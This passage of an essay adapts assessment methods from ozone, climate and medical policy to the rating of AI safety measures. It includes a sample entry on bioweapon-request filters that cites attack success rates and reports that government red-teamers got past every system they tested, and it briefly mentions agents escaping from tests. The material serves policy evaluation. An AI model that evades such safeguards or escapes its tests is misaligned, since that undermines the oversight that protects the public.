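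In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (2002), Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, gives much of the credit to a panel of technical experts. The panel started work soon after governments signed the treaty. It had separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols, and most of its members came from companies that used the chemicals. They judged which substitutes would work in each use and how soon. The panel repeatedly reported that companies could make larger cuts sooner than people had believed, and its judgements usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. Governments then tightened the limits, often strongly influenced by these findings.

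Companies sent their best engineers because they faced a 50% cut and needed help meeting it. The panel gave them access to other firms' experts, with protection from competition law. The organisers limited bias by putting people with different interests in the same group. Companies that sold different substitutes sat with each other and with companies that would have to buy them, and all of them knew enough to challenge an exaggerated claim.

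Parson also argues that such a panel can make a measure more tractable in the course of assessing it. Engineers who met to judge whether a cut was possible found new ways to make it, then persuaded the rest of their industry.

We can't tell how much of the 95% cut was due to the panel. In March 1988, months before the panel existed, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. Falkner (2005) argues that the producers' new technology and the users' plans for switching to it determined the speed of the phase-out. This is partly compatible with Parson's account, since the panel was one of the places where companies worked out those plans. *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) disputes a broader belief, that science drives policy and that policymakers need a single international assessment to present the science. This challenges people who treat the ozone treaty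 as a general model more than it challenges Parson, who claims that engineers helped companies solve particular problems.

The panel's experts had less success with methyl bromide, a pesticide used mainly on strawberries and tomatoes. When several rich countries asked to keep using it after 2005, the committee responsible declined to rule on their claims that they had no alternative, and governments had to call a special meeting to settle the matter. Parson's conditions for success suggest that such panels can fail when companies think they can block a rule, and so have little reason to help, or when they expect a ruling to determine whether they succeed or go under, and so hide what they know.

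The second problem would be serious for AI. Most users of CFCs didn't care which chemical cooled their refrigerators, but the leading AI companies compete to sell what a limit would restrict. A panel of their engineers might work well on protecting model weights, which all the companies want to do, but badly on how far to slow development. A panel of DNA suppliers would be more promising, because they could judge how quickly the whole industry could screen its orders and at what cost.

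Such a panel also judges only whether people can carry out a measure. For ozone, chemists could then calculate what a given cut in CFCs would do to the atmosphere, but nobody can make a similar calculation for a given improvement in the security of model weights.

### Grade the confidence in each finding

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its effects and how to adapt to them, and ways to limit it (mitigation). Evidence on whether carbon taxes work is therefore presented separately from evidence on melting ice.

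Like the United Nations' AI panel, the IPCC is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, but it still assesses policies. *AR6 WGIII Chapter 13*, on national policies, says that deep, long-term cuts in emissions are "best achieved" by institutions that nurture new climate policies and reconsider old ones that support emissions. The chapter tells governments that want such cuts what is likely to work, without telling any government to make them.

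The authors also rate their confidence in each finding on a five-level scale, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees, according to the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*. The IPCC's *AR6 WGIII Chapter 14*, for instance, reports high confidence that international cooperation is having positive and measurable results, but only medium confidence that the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, increased investment in low-carbon technologies.

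Judging evidence and agreement separately would be useful for AI, because experts may agree that outside audits help when hardly anyone has tested them, or disagree about a filter that researchers have tested many times. A single word such as "effective" doesn't distinguish between these cases. However, high confidence that cooperation is working doesn't show how large the effect is, so a government still can't put the finding into a cost-benefit calculation.

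The IPCC's process is also slow and political. Governments approve the summary line by line, and Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* reports that this took more than 150 hours of meetings in 2022. Jack Schick, a former American climate negotiator, notes in the Belfer Center's *Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2016) that governments can remove or qualify findings in that summary but can't change the ozone panel's reports. He also notes that the IPCC's main reports come out every five to seven years. At that pace, several generations of new models might make an AI safeguard obsolete before its first assessment appeared.

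Parson thought the IPCC's early work on mitigation was vague and of little practical use, largely because few people from industry took part. The IPCC's later policy chapters are more specific, but they depend on the available studies. In a doctoral thesis on carbon pricing, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt finds that researchers who evaluate climate policies seldom use the formal methods for combining studies that are standard in some other sciences.

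### Look for the measures that worked

Most evaluations start with a well-known policy and estimate its effect. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, started with falls in emissions and worked back to the policies. Their database covered about 1,500 policies that 41 countries had adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. They predicted each country's emissions from buildings, electricity, industry and transport, based on its economy, population and weather and on the record of similar countries. They then used a computer to search for sudden, lasting drops below the prediction, without giving it the dates when policies had started.

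It found 69 drops, averaging 19%. In 63 cases the country had adopted or tightened at least one relevant policy around the same time. These cuts totaled between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Countries would need to cut about 23 billion tonnes by 2030 to close the gap between their plans and their climate goals.

Most of the successes involved several policies at once. In the buildings sector, bans, such as those on fossil-fuel heating, were associated with a fall in emissions of about 32% when a country combined them with other policies, and about 13% when it used them alone. Taxes were the main exception, doing about as well alone. A policy could also work in one place but not another. *What works* (2025), published by the OECD, which also compiled the database, explains that carbon pricing has not reliably cut emissions from electricity in developing countries, partly because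 the prices were too low.

The method misses any drop in emissions smaller than about 4.5–13%, depending on the case, and any policy that works gradually, so it can't show that 63 policies worked and more than 1,400 failed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies* (2024), Michael Grubb of University College London called the study the most sophisticated so far but said it missed thousands of smaller efforts that add up. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics gave the example of Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which set up the country's carbon budgets but caused no sudden drop that the method could detect.

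The match between drops and policies is also weaker evidence than it looks. The 1,500 policies cover 41 countries and four sectors, an average of about nine per sector in each country over 25 years. If they were spread evenly, a random three-year window would contain at least one about two thirds of the time. Policies tend to cluster, which lowers that figure, but some of the 63 matches are probably coincidences. The evidence is stronger where other studies agree, as they do for the minimum carbon price that Britain introduced for power companies in 2013.

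Researchers can't yet do the same for AI because few countries have AI safety laws, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. They would also need an outcome that every country measured in the same way for years. A count of serious AI incidents might work if companies had to report them under one definition, and regulators could start collecting that data now.

### Rate the treatment separately from the disease

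In medicine, how common or deadly a disease is doesn't determine how strong the evidence for treating it is. Many medical organisations, including the World Health Organization, use a method called GRADE to rate their certainty about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low.

Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome that matters to patients, such as death or pain. According to *Core GRADE 4* (2025), evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating and evidence from other studies starts with a low one. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are biased, disagree for no clear reason, include too few people, or concern different patients or outcomes from the ones that matter. They also lower it if researchers have probably left bad results unpublished. Reviewers should suspect this when the studies are small and paid for by industry. A very large effect can raise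 the rating of a well-conducted study that wasn't randomised.

*Core GRADE 6* (Guyatt and colleagues, 2025) explains that the results go into a table that gives each effect in both relative and absolute terms, along with the certainty and the reasons for it. A drug that prevents a quarter of deaths saves 50 of every 1,000 patients whose risk of dying is 20%, but only one of every 1,000 whose risk is 0.4%. Two doctors can agree on the relative effect, *e*, while disagreeing about the patient's risk, *p*.

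Deciding whether to recommend the drug is a further step, and Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* lists a separate paper on it. An AI panel that isn't allowed to recommend policies could therefore rate the evidence and leave the recommendation to governments.

For example, the 2025 trial that tested whether AI helped novices with laboratory work would start with a rating of high because it was randomised. But its results are compatible with anything from AI raising the success rate by about six percentage points to lowering it by about nine. Reviewers usually take off two levels when the range includes both an important benefit and an important harm, which would reduce the rating to low. They would probably take off another level because finishing a laboratory task is only a proxy for causing an epidemic.

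Medical researchers have learned to distrust proxy outcomes. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often came before sudden death. A large randomised trial then found that two of these drugs increased deaths even though they suppressed irregular heartbeats. About 8% of the patients on them died within roughly ten months, compared with about 3.5% of those on a placebo.

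GRADE would be of limited use for ranking AI measures by their effect on catastrophe, since nearly all would get the lowest rating. That rating would mean that nobody knows the effect, so it wouldn't be evidence that the measure doesn't work. The method is more useful for the earlier steps, where some measures have much better evidence than others.

### A sample entry for an AI measure

An AI assessment could combine these methods in a short entry for each measure. Here is one for a law that would require developers of the most capable models to install filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Its findings come from studies of AI safeguards, and its ratings apply GRADE only roughly.

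| | What is known | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | The filter refuses the request, the attacker gives up or finds no other help, and fewer people can make a dangerous virus | Nobody has observed the later steps |
| Success of attacks on the model | Fell from 86% to 4.4% in a developer's test with 10,000 machine-written attacks | Moderate |
| Resistance to experts | British government testers got past every system they examined; one took ten minutes, another over seven hours | Moderate |
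| Effect on epidemics | No estimate for filters alone | Very low |
| Cost | 24% more computing power; 0.38 percentage points more refusals of ordinary requests | Moderate |
| Compliance | Three leading companies strengthened such protections in 2025, largely by choice; a law can't reach copies of open models that people have already downloaded | Low |
| Possible backfire | A company may release a dangerous model because it trusts the filter | Very low |
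| Disagreement | 51–84% of surveyed experts agreed that filtering is effective, depending on the risk; the survey didn't ask how effective | Not rated |

The developer ran its test with and without the filter, so the evidence starts with a rating of high, but the rating drops one level because the company was testing its own product. It would drop at least one more level if the test were used as evidence about real attackers, who can keep trying.

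The entry should end with an estimate of the law's effect. In an example with invented figures, half of the danger from AI-assisted biological attacks would come through the models the law covers if nobody used filters, and the rest through open models. A filter stops 30–80% of attackers, but half of those it stops succeed with an open model instead, so it removes 15–40% of the danger from each model that has one. If every covered developer installed a filter because of the law, the law would remove 7.5–20% of the total danger.

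But suppose that developers responsible for four fifths of the danger from covered models would use filters anyway. The law then affects only the remaining fifth, and it removes about 2–5% of the danger that would exist without it. A legislator who had read only that filters are "very effective", or that they cut successful attacks by 95%, would probably have expected a much larger reduction. Given the 2–5% estimate, she might still vote for the law if it was cheap, and she could see that its effect depends mainly on how many developers lack filters and how many attackers would switch to open models.

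The row on disagreement is the weakest. A panel could improve it by asking each member what share of the risk the law would remove and why. If one member said 2% because attackers would use open models, and another said 30% because most attackers are lazy, readers would know to look for evidence of how many attackers would switch to open models. The entry should also include a date and a result that would change it, such as one from a new laboratory trial comparing novices who use filtered models with novices who use unfiltered ones.

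An entry like this takes about a page, so a report as long as the *International AI Safety Report* would have room for the main measures, including licensing and a pause. Readers could see that most of the rows for licensing and a pause were nearly empty.

### What AI cannot borrow

All these methods depend on something that happens repeatedly. Hospitals count deaths, countries report their emissions every year, and instruments monitor the chemicals that destroy ozone. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so there are no repeated trials in which a measure could succeed or fail, and a better report format can't supply them.

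Toxicology faces the most similar difficulty. A chemical in drinking water may cause so few cancers that no study could detect them, so scientists give animals much larger doses and use the results to estimate the harm from small ones. AI researchers can similarly study minor failures, such as agents that escape from a test, and estimate which safeguards would prevent a major one. But they have to extrapolate from weaker systems to stronger ones, which is the reverse of what toxicologists do.
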